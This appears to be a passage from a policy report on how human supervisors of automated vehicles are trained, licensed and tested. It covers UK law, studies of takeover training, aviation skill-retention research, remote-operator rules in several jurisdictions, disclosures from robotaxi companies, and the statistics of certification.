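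The department also asked for evidence on how safely people resume control after disengaging, and whether to lift any of the existing bans on other activities. It asked whether to state a minimum transition period, as Regulation 157 does, and how long it should be. It also asked whether the transition procedure should vary with the situation or with the user, which would allow the adaptive time budgets that some researchers favour. Finally, it asked whether different makes of car should use standard alerts and controls. A standard design would help anyone who changes cars and make training more useful, because people could apply what they learned in one car to the next.

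In June 2026, the department's web page for the call listed no government response. That month, however, the government published its response to an earlier call about the safety principles that will guide authorisation. The minister Simon Lightwood announced that response and a consultation on a draft of the principles in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

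*Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) proposes ten principles and a safety standard equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. One principle is that vehicles should detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, a task French law gives partly to the user. Another is that they should recognise their own limits and have a strategy for approaching them. The draft explicitly excludes the handover of control to a user-in-charge, which the government intends to cover elsewhere in the rules. The government also promises a later consultation on the details of authorisation. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). ITS UK, an industry body, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*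 (2026).

The UN's vehicle forum adopted new international rules on automated driving systems in June 2026, but these do not specify the length of the transition period either. The Department for Transport noted that the draft set no minimum and left manufacturers to justify their choice in a safety case, which is close to what the Law Commissions had recommended. The rules also require manufacturers to run a safety management system and to report on how their vehicles perform in use. According to the consultation document, they were expected to come into force in early 2027.

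The provisions on the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law on 20 May 2024. The official text of sections 46 to 52 still marked them as prospective that August, meaning they needed a further step to come into force. Even once in force, they protect nobody until a car is authorised. Under section 2, the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles, and in September 2026 the government was still collecting views on the draft. Until a car is authorised, the person at the wheel is its driver and has to watch the road, whatever the car can do.

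## What a supervisor must be able to do, and what training achieves

A British user-in-charge will have to pass only the ordinary driving test, which assesses how well a person controls a car and interprets conditions on the road. It does not assess whether the person knows what an automated system cannot do, can tell which system is on, or trusts it to the right degree. A supervisor needs all of these abilities, and an examiner would have to test them separately because people can be good at one and bad at another.

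### The components of competence

| Component | One way to test it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system's limits | Show video clips of roads and ask where the system will work | The driver switches it on in roadworks |
| Knowing which mode the car is in | Ask at random moments who has to watch the road | She reads emails when she should be monitoring |
| Trusting the system to the right degree | Compare how closely she watches with how often the system errs | She never looks up, or never uses a system that would help her |
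| Reading a scene quickly | Let her look up for a few seconds, then ask what is in the next lane | She pulls out in front of a van |
| Controlling the vehicle by hand | Measure her steering and braking after a takeover | She sees the van but swerves into it |

Suppose a driving instructor replaces a BMW 7 Series that has Personal Pilot L3 with a new iX3. She handles a car expertly and reads traffic well. In a traffic queue she switches on the Motorway Assistant, wrongly assumes that it watches the road as her old car did, and opens her email. Her driving skill doesn't help while she is looking at a screen. A colleague who has memorised the iX3's manual would know that the system can follow old lane markings and would take over in good time, but he might then change lanes without checking his mirrors.

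Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, point out that the demands on drivers grow with the variety of systems on sale, because each has its own functions and limits and gives the driver a different role. Drivers who misunderstand a system also tend to misjudge how far to trust it. Merriman, Revell and Plant, in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, report that drivers who overestimate a system may switch it on in unsuitable conditions or fail to take over, while those who underestimate it may leave it off when it would be safe to use.

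How much a driver should trust the automation depends on the car. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, cite 2022 road tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, in which five partial automation systems made an error, such as leaving the lane or failing to slow down, about once every eight miles. Errors that frequent remind a driver to keep watching, but the driver of a more reliable car has to learn about its limits another way.

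### Trials of training

Most drivers have no formal instruction in partial automation and learn mainly by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). Researchers have tested several alternatives, usually in simulators and with small groups.

Merriman and colleagues tested how training affects drivers' decisions about whether to switch on an automated driving system. The system could drive itself on some roads, needed monitoring on others and was unsafe on the rest. Fifteen drivers got no training, 15 got an owner's manual and 15 got an online video course that included an acronym for the steps in switching the system on. In five simulated situations, both trained groups made better decisions than the untrained group. The video course led to no better decisions than the manual, but people who took it found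 the decisions easier and had a better understanding of when the system was suitable. Basic information therefore seems to help, even when it comes only from a manual. A manual may be less useful under time pressure, since Zhang, Kim and Brennan mention an earlier study in which reading one did not improve decisions about taking over from the automation.

Zhang, Kim and Brennan ran two trials with 60 drivers each. In the first, everyone learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they fail. One group also answered questions and received feedback, while another had extra lessons on distraction and overtrust. In the second, drivers learned from a video or in a real car. Half of each group only watched a demonstration, and the other half practised by answering questions about the video or driving the car on a closed course.

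Every kind of training improved the drivers' scores on a knowledge test. Feedback raised scores the most in the first trial, and time in a real car raised them more than video in the second. The drivers then faced situations in a simulator that the systems could not handle, and no kind of training led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off. Everyone in both trials had some training, so the trials could not test whether training is better than none. The results suggest that a higher score on a knowledge test does not reliably predict what a driver will do, although groups of 15 or 20 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

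Safe-D's *Driver Training for Automated Vehicle Technology*, an American project that used a simulator and a test track, also reports no differences in knowledge, trust or performance between types of training, but concludes that any training increases trust compared with none. Increased trust is an improvement only if drivers trusted the system too little beforehand.

Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, taught CHAT ("check, assess, takeover"), a procedure for taking over from a Level 3 car. Drivers first check themselves, the mirrors, the blind spot and any hazards. They then assess their position, the road and what to do next before taking the controls. In a simulator study with 24 people, some learned CHAT from an interactive presentation and others read a manual. The car drove itself for ten minutes, then gave 60 seconds' notice of the handover.

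People who had learned CHAT checked their mirrors 47 times on average during the automated drive and the handover, compared with 17 times for those who had read the manual. They first looked at the road 7.3 seconds after the notice and stopped their other activity 1.8 seconds later. The manual group took 21.3 seconds to look up and another 11.2 seconds to stop their other activity. Ten of eleven CHAT drivers noticed a car following dangerously close behind, but only three drivers in the manual group did. However, the researchers found no difference in how well the two groups drove after taking over.

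Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed trial of takeover practice, reported in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*. They divided 48 new drivers into three groups of 16. The first received only basic instructions. The second also had lessons on the system's limits, recent crashes and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons, then practised a takeover four times with feedback on speed and accuracy. Everyone then faced four takeovers at roadworks or in fog, with 6 or 10 seconds' warning, while doing sums or a memory task on a screen.

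Both groups that had the lessons took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the group with basic instructions, and practice made no further difference to speed. The practice group kept about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the group with basic instructions. Wang and colleagues credit the practice, but the difference in lane position between the practice group and the lessons-only group was not statistically significant. The evidence that practice made takeovers less demanding is stronger, because the practice group rated its workload lower than both other groups did.

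The content of the lessons may matter as much as the method. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared lessons about a partial automation system's limits, lessons about the driver's responsibility and no training. When the road gave no hint of trouble ahead, drivers taught about responsibility took fewer glances of three seconds or more at another task than either of the other groups. Drivers taught about limits took over more slowly than those with no training. In interviews with participants for a doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) found that lessons on limits may put new users off these systems. A list of limits may be too long to recall in an emergency, but a driver can always apply the rule that she must watch the road.

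### Skill, familiarity or expecting the alert

A driver who takes over faster after training may have gained a skill, become familiar with the alert, or learned to expect it. In the meta-analysis of takeover times, people took over about a second faster the second time, even without a training course. Wang's team gave everyone a practice drive with one takeover request before the training, so familiarity with the alert alone is unlikely to explain why the groups differed.

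Expectation is a more likely explanation. Before the takeover request came, both groups that had the lessons spent 11 to 13 percentage points more time looking at the road than the group with basic instructions. A driver who has been looking ahead has less to find out when the request comes. The practice group was no faster than the lessons-only group, which suggests that four practice takeovers did not make people quicker at taking over. The practice group also completed fewer sums, so its members seem to have given up some of the freedom a Level 3 car is meant to provide.

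A similar question arises with CHAT, because the course told drivers to check their mirrors and the researchers then counted mirror checks. Noticing the car behind is stronger evidence, because it shows that the checks gave drivers useful information. Drivers had a minute's notice, which was plenty of time for the procedure, but some unexpected obstacles would leave them only a few seconds.

To establish that training produces a lasting skill, researchers would have to test people months later, without warning them that a request was coming, and on a problem the course had not covered. Shaw and colleagues tested people once, and Wang and colleagues tested people immediately after the training. DeGuzman and Donmez included some events that their course had not covered, and found additional benefits for the events it had covered. This suggests that people learned partly to recognise particular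 situations, which is useful as long as the course includes the right ones.

There is also little evidence about training people who supervise vehicles for a living. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) found no trials of training in driver assistance systems for novice, commercial or other professional drivers. Wang and colleagues have since tested training with novices, but an employer designing a course for safety drivers still has to extrapolate from studies of ordinary motorists.

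### What pilots remember and what they forget

Unused skills fade at different rates. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

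Casner and colleagues think this research influenced the rules on how recently pilots must have flown. At the time of their study, a pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly in visual conditions without passengers. For flying by instruments, which is more mentally demanding, the limit was six months. These rules deal with pilots who stop flying, so they are less suited to airline pilots, who fly constantly but leave much of the work to the automation.

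To find out what such pilots could still do, Casner's team tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation, including the autopilot, the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), the navigation computer and the system that warns of instrument failures.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
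| Follow assigned courses, speeds and altitudes on arrival without autopilot or flight director | Missed 13 of 144 targets, compared with 5 of 144 on autopilot |
| Navigate to a radio beacon | 15 of 16 pilots succeeded |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 were wrong by miles |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 failed |
| Deal with a faulty altimeter | All 16 noticed a problem, but 12 followed the instrument off their assigned altitude |
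| Deal with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 set off the stall warning, 8 of them at least four times |

The small decline in control during the arrival was not statistically significant. Most pilots also remembered how to use the old navigation equipment, but many failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and prepare for the next step. Only one completed the whole navigation task without an error. A component of competence can be very narrow. In the altimeter test, pilots were good at noticing a fault but much worse at avoiding its consequences.

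Casner's team asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they let their minds wander. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers had no record of how well each pilot had navigated before relying on automation, so the pilots who made more errors may always have been less attentive or less able.

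Other studies are less reassuring about manual control. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach without automation. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen reported that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. The disagreement with Casner may arise partly because Casner's team counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured average deviation, which also reflects small errors. Manual control seems to deteriorate, but less dangerously than navigation and diagnosis.

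Airlines try to keep these skills fresh mainly through recurrent training and, in many cases, by letting pilots switch off some of the automation on normal flights. Both methods work only for the skills that pilots practise. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew without the autopilot, but only two ever switched off the flight director as well, and none practised the older form of navigation. Seven said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the failures no better than the others, possibly because the sessions repeat a few familiar faults. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of the mental tasks, for which simulators on ordinary computers may be enough. *Flying the Needles* suggests rotating long-haul pilots through short-haul routes, where they land more often.

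### What carries over to motorists

The aviation findings suggest that experienced drivers who still drive by hand on most days will largely keep their steering and braking skills. But Casner and colleagues warn that their results assume a high level of skill at the start. A person who passes her test and lets the car do most of the driving from the first week may never reach that level.

Much of what the pilots had forgotten has no equivalent in a car, because motorists no longer need to navigate without a computer, but drivers do still have to diagnose faults. The driver of the iX3 has to realise that the car is following the wrong lane markings, and steering by hand every day gives her little practice at that. She also has less time than the pilots, because a car heading for a barrier will reach it within seconds. Half the pilots set off four or more stall warnings before they solved the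 airspeed problem, and they could do so because they had height to spare.

An airline can test its pilots regularly and dismiss those who fail, and a second pilot can catch mistakes. In Casner's experiment, the copilot was told not to point out problems, so the pilots might have made fewer errors on a real flight. Private motorists have no employer to test their driving, get no recurrent training and often drive alone. Even professional training can leave out important information. Shaw and colleagues cite reports that pilots of the Boeing 737 Max received a short computer course that did not mention a new automated system, which then failed in two fatal crashes.

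### The Transport Committee and the government

In *Self-driving vehicles* (2023), the UK House of Commons Transport Committee warned that people who drive less may become less skilled, yet have to take over from their cars at short notice in difficult conditions. The committee recommended a national strategy for human driving, with possible changes to the driving test and a plan to ensure that all drivers understand self-driving vehicles and maintain the skills to take control.

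The committee's witnesses had different ideas of what the driver's job would be. Becky Guy of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents said that the driver becomes a "system supervisor" and that the real challenge is to keep that person engaged. David Wong of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the car industry's trade body, said in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) that a Level 3 user only has to be alert to a request to take over. A course on handovers could cover most of what users need if Wong is right, but it would leave out how to stay engaged, which Guy considers the real challenge.

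The road safety charity IAM RoadSmart urged the government and car makers to prioritise driver training, WhichEV reported. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, agreed that training can help but thought the difficulty would be "making that training happen". In the University of Nottingham's *Driver training essential automated vehicles study suggests*, he asked when anyone had last met a person who had read a new car's manual. The manufacturers' trade body told the committee about principles it had published for marketing self-driving vehicles. Honest marketing can prevent some misunderstandings about what a car can do, but it doesn't give drivers practice at taking over.

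The minister responsible told the committee that driving skill was unlikely to decline in the short term, because people would use self-driving features only on major roads. He accepted that the government would have to watch the issue. His argument seems reasonable for experienced drivers, who would still handle every junction and side street themselves. It is less convincing for new drivers, who may get little practice on motorways, where they would most often have to take over from the car.

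In its November 2023 reply, the government said that work was under way on drivers' "education, training and licensing needs", and mentioned recent changes to the Highway Code and communication materials. The House of Commons Transport Committee welcomed this but wanted more detail. The government did not commit to changing the test, and two years later it was still asking for evidence on whether users-in-charge need specific training. In China, according to Wang and colleagues, 2025 guidelines from the Ministry of Public Security require car makers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems.

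A new driving test would be a slow remedy because it would not affect the about 40 million people in Britain who already hold a licence. A short course when somebody buys or hires an automated car would reach experienced drivers sooner. It could also cover the particular system in that car, which a general test cannot do.

### Training and attention

Even a good course may not keep drivers attentive once they are used to the car. Shaw and colleagues, who also worked on the five-day commuting study, add that as people got better at controlling the car, they made less and less effort to find out what was happening around them. They also stayed absorbed in their other activities for longer each day, despite the researchers' specific instructions.

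Lessons about responsibility can counteract this for a while. In two of the simulator trials, they led people to look at the road more. But those trials measured attention over short drives, when the lesson was fresh and participants knew researchers were watching. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts through months of uneventful commuting. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that telling drivers to pay attention is not enough.

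Training can improve what people know and what they do while engaged, but keeping them engaged is a different problem. A course could teach the driver of the iX3 to recognise a shifted lane and steer calmly past the barriers, but she can use that knowledge only if she is looking at the road when the car starts to follow the old markings.

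## Licences and certificates for supervisors, and what they can prove

Safety drivers and remote staff have employers who can train and retest them, so governments can require more of them than of private motorists. Several governments have written rules for these jobs since 2021, but some approve the individual supervisor and others approve the company that runs the vehicles. Future Transport News reported that Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim of the University of Warwick told an industry conference in 2025 that there was no agreed global standard for training, licensing or assessing remote operators.

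### Laws and voluntary guidance

Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act allows Level 4 vehicles to run in approved areas with no driver on board, provided that a "technical supervisor" is responsible for them. The supervisor must monitor the vehicle and deactivate it if it gets into difficulty, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. The law firm Luther adds that the supervisor must be a natural person, so a company cannot fill the role itself. The role meets the requirement in international rules for a human who can switch a driverless vehicle off.

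The details are in an ordinance that took effect on 1 July 2022. The Federal Council, which represents the German states, recommended easier entry requirements than the draft contained. JD Supra reported that it wanted to drop the engineering degree requirement and accept people with regular training and relevant professional experience. This seems sensible, because an engineering degree is weak evidence that someone can judge a traffic scene on a screen. Remote driving needs separate rules, which the German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport drafted in its *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024).

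France also requires individuals to be authorised, and to hold a driving licence for the vehicle's category, before they carry out a "remote intervention", such as telling the vehicle to start, change or stop a manoeuvre, approving one that it proposes, or changing its route. A decree of August 2022 distinguishes the operator, who does this work, from a supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding guide, points out that remote staff also do safety work outside the legal definition. People who do only that work don't need the statutory authorisation, but the company must set terms for authorising them in its safety management system.

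Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving took effect on 1 March 2025. An operator located in Switzerland must monitor driverless vehicles in real time, and counts as the driver while driving one remotely. Roland Scherwey and Raphael Murri, who led a study of minimum requirements for the Swiss roads authority, told Sauvain in *When no one is behind the wheel* that Swiss law did not yet prescribe a standard course. Their study recommends compulsory certification for each level of remote work, from monitoring to driving, with simulated emergencies, instruction in the law and stress management, and regular recertification.

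Britain plans to license companies as no-user-in-charge operators under the Automated Vehicles Act. A licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys that have nobody ready to drive. The Law Commissions recommended that applicants show good repute, adequate finances and competence, and submit a safety case explaining how they would run the service safely. They expected staff to respond when a vehicle needed help, not to watch every journey continuously. Ministers have to set up the scheme through regulations. Texas also regulates the fleet. After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, it introduced rules that require licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

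Two voluntary documents offer employers more detailed guidance. BSI Flex 1887, from Britain's national standards body, covers human factors in remote operation. *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants. It was issued in August 2026 by an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), and published by SAE International. It is also meant to standardise how companies describe their remote assistance programmes to outsiders. Regulators may refer to either document, but neither gives anyone a licence.

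| Scheme | Legal force | Who has to qualify | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Law | The individual | Qualifications set by the 2022 ordinance |
| France | Law | The individual | An authorisation and a licence for the vehicle's category |
| Switzerland | Law | The individual | A workplace in Switzerland, but no standard course |
| California | Law | The individual and the company | A driving licence, company certification and, for people who drive, a state permit |
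| Texas | Law | The company | A licence and an emergency response plan |
| Britain | Law, not yet in operation | The company | Good repute, adequate finances and competence |
| BSI Flex 1887 | Voluntary | Nobody | Guidance on human factors |
| AVSC guidance | Voluntary | Nobody | Guidance on training and assessment |

### California's rules for three jobs

California adopted the most detailed American rules on 28 April 2026. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, issued by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, sets different requirements for safety drivers (called test drivers in the text), remote drivers and remote assistants.

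| Requirement | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Held for at least three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with an injury, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | The same | No state requirement |
| Who trains and certifies | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, for each type of task | The manufacturer, for each type of request |
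| Limit on working hours | Heavy commercial vehicles only | Heavy commercial vehicles only | None |

The course for test drivers must include instruction at the wheel on what the system can and cannot do, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The manufacturer must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology, so that a novice does not supervise an early prototype. Remote staff must learn about the automated system and their own tools, and when to pass a problem to someone else.

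California issues permits without examining test drivers' skill. The manufacturer certifies that each driver has a suitable record and has finished the training course, and sends the Department of Motor Vehicles an outline of the course. The department enforces the rules on driving records. It once suspended the permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company, for using test drivers with safety violations, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to remove anyone who no longer qualifies, but they set no interval for retesting.

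### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. The companies' answers are the best public record of what employers require of such staff when the law lets them decide. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. The other six companies wrote similar letters.

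| Company | Driving licence | Training and assessment | Shift | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments | 12 hours | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | US | Course of several days, simulator test, then supervised work with real vehicles | 7¾ hours | Michigan |
| Motional | US, with a few exceptions | About 60 days in class, on a closed course and on the job | Not given | Nevada |
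| Nuro | US | Structured qualification programme | Not given | United States |
| Tesla | US, held for three years | Classroom, time at the wheel, simulated cases and approval by a team leader | About 7½ hours of active work | Texas and California |
| Waymo | US or Philippine | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months | About 9 hours | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
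| Zoox | Valid licence | Company training, regular tests and audits | Not given | United States |

All seven companies train their staff, but their courses would be hard to compare even if they published the pass marks. Waymo gives the clearest account of renewal. It recertifies agents every six months and, if an agent makes a mistake, immediately suspends their certificate until they have had more training. Tesla audits a random sample of cases and takes people off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge.

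Companies also check whether staff are fit for duty. At May Mobility, remote assistants answer questions about sleep and sobriety before each shift, and a manager assesses them. The assistants take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo gives random drug and alcohol tests to 45% of its agents every three months. Aurora lets staff report fatigue without penalty, but its 12-hour shifts are the longest any of the companies disclosed. California limits the hours of people who drive lorries remotely, but not of those who only give advice to the automated system.

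### Individual licences and employers' certificates

An individual licence lets the state, not the employer, decide who may do the job. The holder can take it to a new employer, and the state can withdraw it even if the company wants to keep that person. An employer that certifies its own staff has a reason to lower the pass mark when it is short of people. But the employer knows its system best and can update the training when the software changes. A person certified to advise one company's vehicles may never have seen the interface another company uses.

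California requires permits for people who drive remotely and company certificates for those who advise. The distinction makes sense because remote driving resembles ordinary driving, for which the state already has licences and records. However, it depends on a clear boundary between driving and advising, and some companies' tools are close to that boundary. Tesla's remote assistants may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). A Waymo tool lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, although nobody had used it outside training. A sensible rule would depend on which controls the employee can use, whatever their job title.

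The Swiss researchers found that people could drive a vehicle remotely with a delay of 850 milliseconds at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle travels 1.4 metres during the delay. At Tesla's maximum speed, it would travel 3.8 metres. The Swiss team said it knew of no tested concepts for faster driving of this kind. Tesla's delay may be much shorter, but the company did not give Markey a figure.

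The drawback of California's approach is that the department sees how a company teaches but not how well its staff perform. Regulators could let employers design the course and still ask how many people failed it, what errors staff made on duty and what the company did about them. That would make it harder for employers to pass everyone.

### Local driving licences

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that anyone who influences a vehicle on American roads should generally hold an American licence, because road rules differ between countries. It found that Waymo was the only company in which a substantial share of the remote staff lacked one. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine licence, a clean driving record and a set level of English. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told the Assembly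 committee that it accepts foreign licences.

Waymo replied in its letter that the overseas agents learn local road rules and only give advice. A specialised team in the United States handles collisions, contact with the police and other complex cases. The agents' advice can still matter. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A foreign driver might not know this kind of local rule, but Markey's office did not know whether the assistant held an American licence, so the case does not show that a licence would have helped.

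A driving licence is also a poor measure of the ability to give advice. It shows that someone could control a car and knew the rules on the day of the test, which may have been 30 years ago, but not that they can interpret a camera image or describe a safe path. Requiring a licence also excludes people who could do the job. A few of Motional's remote staff cannot get one because of a physical disability, but their work does not involve turning a steering wheel.

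A licence gives the employer access to a driving record, and Aurora gives this as a reason for requiring one. But a test of local road rules, with questions about school buses, emergency vehicles and police signals, would address Markey's concern more directly than a licence would. A company could give the test to staff in Arizona as well as Manila, since the Arizona staff may also advise cars in states where they have never driven.

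### Where remote staff may work

Switzerland requires its operators to be in the country, while California's rules do not. Markey's office objects to overseas staff partly because of delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Delay is a weak argument against remote assistance from abroad, though it would be a serious one against driving a car from there. The vehicle keeps driving itself or waits during the seconds an agent takes to reply, so an extra tenth of a second each way hardly matters. Scherwey and Murri said delay has virtually no effect on safety when the operator only assists or monitors.

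Legal control is a better reason to keep staff in the country. An inspector can visit an office in Arizona without notice, and a court can order its staff to give evidence. Both are harder in another country. Markey's office also worries that foreign law may not protect data as well. Waymo replies that its supervisors oversee the overseas vendors and that it runs centres in several places so that one can take over if another fails. A regulator could accept overseas assistants provided it can inspect their workplace and records.

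A proposal in Minneapolis would require a human behind the wheel of Waymo's vehicles. Hughes (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* that safety was a large part of the motive, but protecting drivers' jobs was a larger one. The human supervisor would have to watch a system that rarely fails, which people find very hard. The rule would therefore improve safety less than its supporters might expect, though it would preserve jobs.

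### How many vehicles one person can oversee

Waymo treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but the figures in its letter are enough to estimate it. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) published the same numbers. Khastgir said in 2025 that people believed Waymo had one operator per car, and that Cruise had used about 1.5 per vehicle while it was running. Those counts may include other support staff, and Waymo's own figures are better evidence for Waymo.

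Whether 43 vehicles are too many depends on what the person does. Someone who has to monitor them all will notice faults more slowly as the number grows, as people did in the radar experiment. Waymo's agents answer requests instead of monitoring. A vehicle sends a request to whichever qualified agent is free, and the agent replies before moving on to another vehicle. Each agent handles one vehicle at a time, which is also the limit Scherwey and Murri give for assisting or driving.

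The number of people needed for this kind of work follows from a simple formula:

agents busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Suppose that each of 3,000 vehicles requests help twice an hour and that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On average 50 agents will be busy, so a team of 70 can cope. If something makes every vehicle request help six times an hour, 18,000 requests will arrive each hour. The 70 agents can answer only 8,400 of them, and the company needs 150 agents. These rates are invented because no company disclosed how often its vehicles request help. Waymo says its vehicles usually resolve their own questions before an agent answers.

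San Francisco had such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Greater skill would have made little difference if there were too few agents to answer.

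A fixed ratio would handle this problem poorly. One agent for every 43 cars may be wasteful on a quiet night and far too few in a blackout, and fewer agents are needed as the vehicles improve. California sets no ratio, but companies must explain how they decide how many agents to have available. Since July 2026, they have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Zoox says it takes robotaxis out of service if its remote staff become too busy, which seems a better safeguard than a ratio based on an average day. A limit on the number of vehicles per agent would be easier to justify in Switzerland, where the law requires real-time monitoring.

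### Can a test predict performance on duty?

There is a serious argument that certificates don't show that staff are reliable, even when a company has enough staff and all of them are certified. A certificate is meaningful only if its test predicts how the holder will perform on duty. The events that matter most on duty are rare, and a person's attention varies by the hour. An afternoon's test contains few such events and covers only one state of mind, so it cannot establish reliability.

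The number of events needed is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a supervisor fails to deal with a critical event, and suppose that an examiner stages n events that are independent of one another. The chance of handling all of them correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, the examiner needs a test that somebody with a failure rate of p would pass no more than 5% of the time:

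(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the candidate needs 299 faultless trials. For 0.1%, it is 2,994.2, so the candidate needs 2,995. Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the number of trials needed.

| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless trials needed | Test time at 30 minutes a trial | Time on duty at one event a month |
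|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 14½ hours | 2.4 years |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours | 25 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 hours | 250 years |

Half an hour per trial is reasonable, because a monitoring test has to include the uneventful period in which attention declines. At that rate, an examiner would need about 37 working weeks to show that one person's failure rate is below 0.1%. A test short enough to be practical proves very little. Someone who handles ten staged events correctly could still have a failure rate as high as 26%. With four events, the number in Wang's trial of takeover training, the rate could be as high as 53%.

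The strict test would also reject many good candidates. A supervisor with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% standard, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. The examiner could allow one mistake, but would then need 473 trials for the same confidence.

More trials do not solve the problem of varying attention. Imagine a safety driver who misses 0.2% of critical events when fresh but 5% during the dullest fifth of the shift. The average failure rate is

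0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.16%

which is above the 1% standard. If the examiner tests this driver only when fresh, the driver has a 55% chance of passing all 299 trials. The result would be an accurate measurement of the wrong thing, because 86% of the failures happen in the dull fifth. The formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the job, and a morning in a test centre is not.

### What a short test can do

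This argument shows that a certificate cannot establish a very low failure rate. Certificates still have some use, because a short test can exclude people who plainly cannot do the job.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 10 trials | Chance of passing 299 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically none |
| 20% | 11% | Practically none |
| 5% | 60% | Practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 5% |
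| 0.1% | 99% | 74% |

A test of ten trials will catch nearly everyone who fails half the time and most people who fail one time in five, but it can hardly distinguish a 1% failure rate from 0.1%. The ordinary driving test has the same limitation, and few people would abolish it. But it is a mistake to treat a supervisor's certificate as proof of reliability and omit other safeguards because of it.

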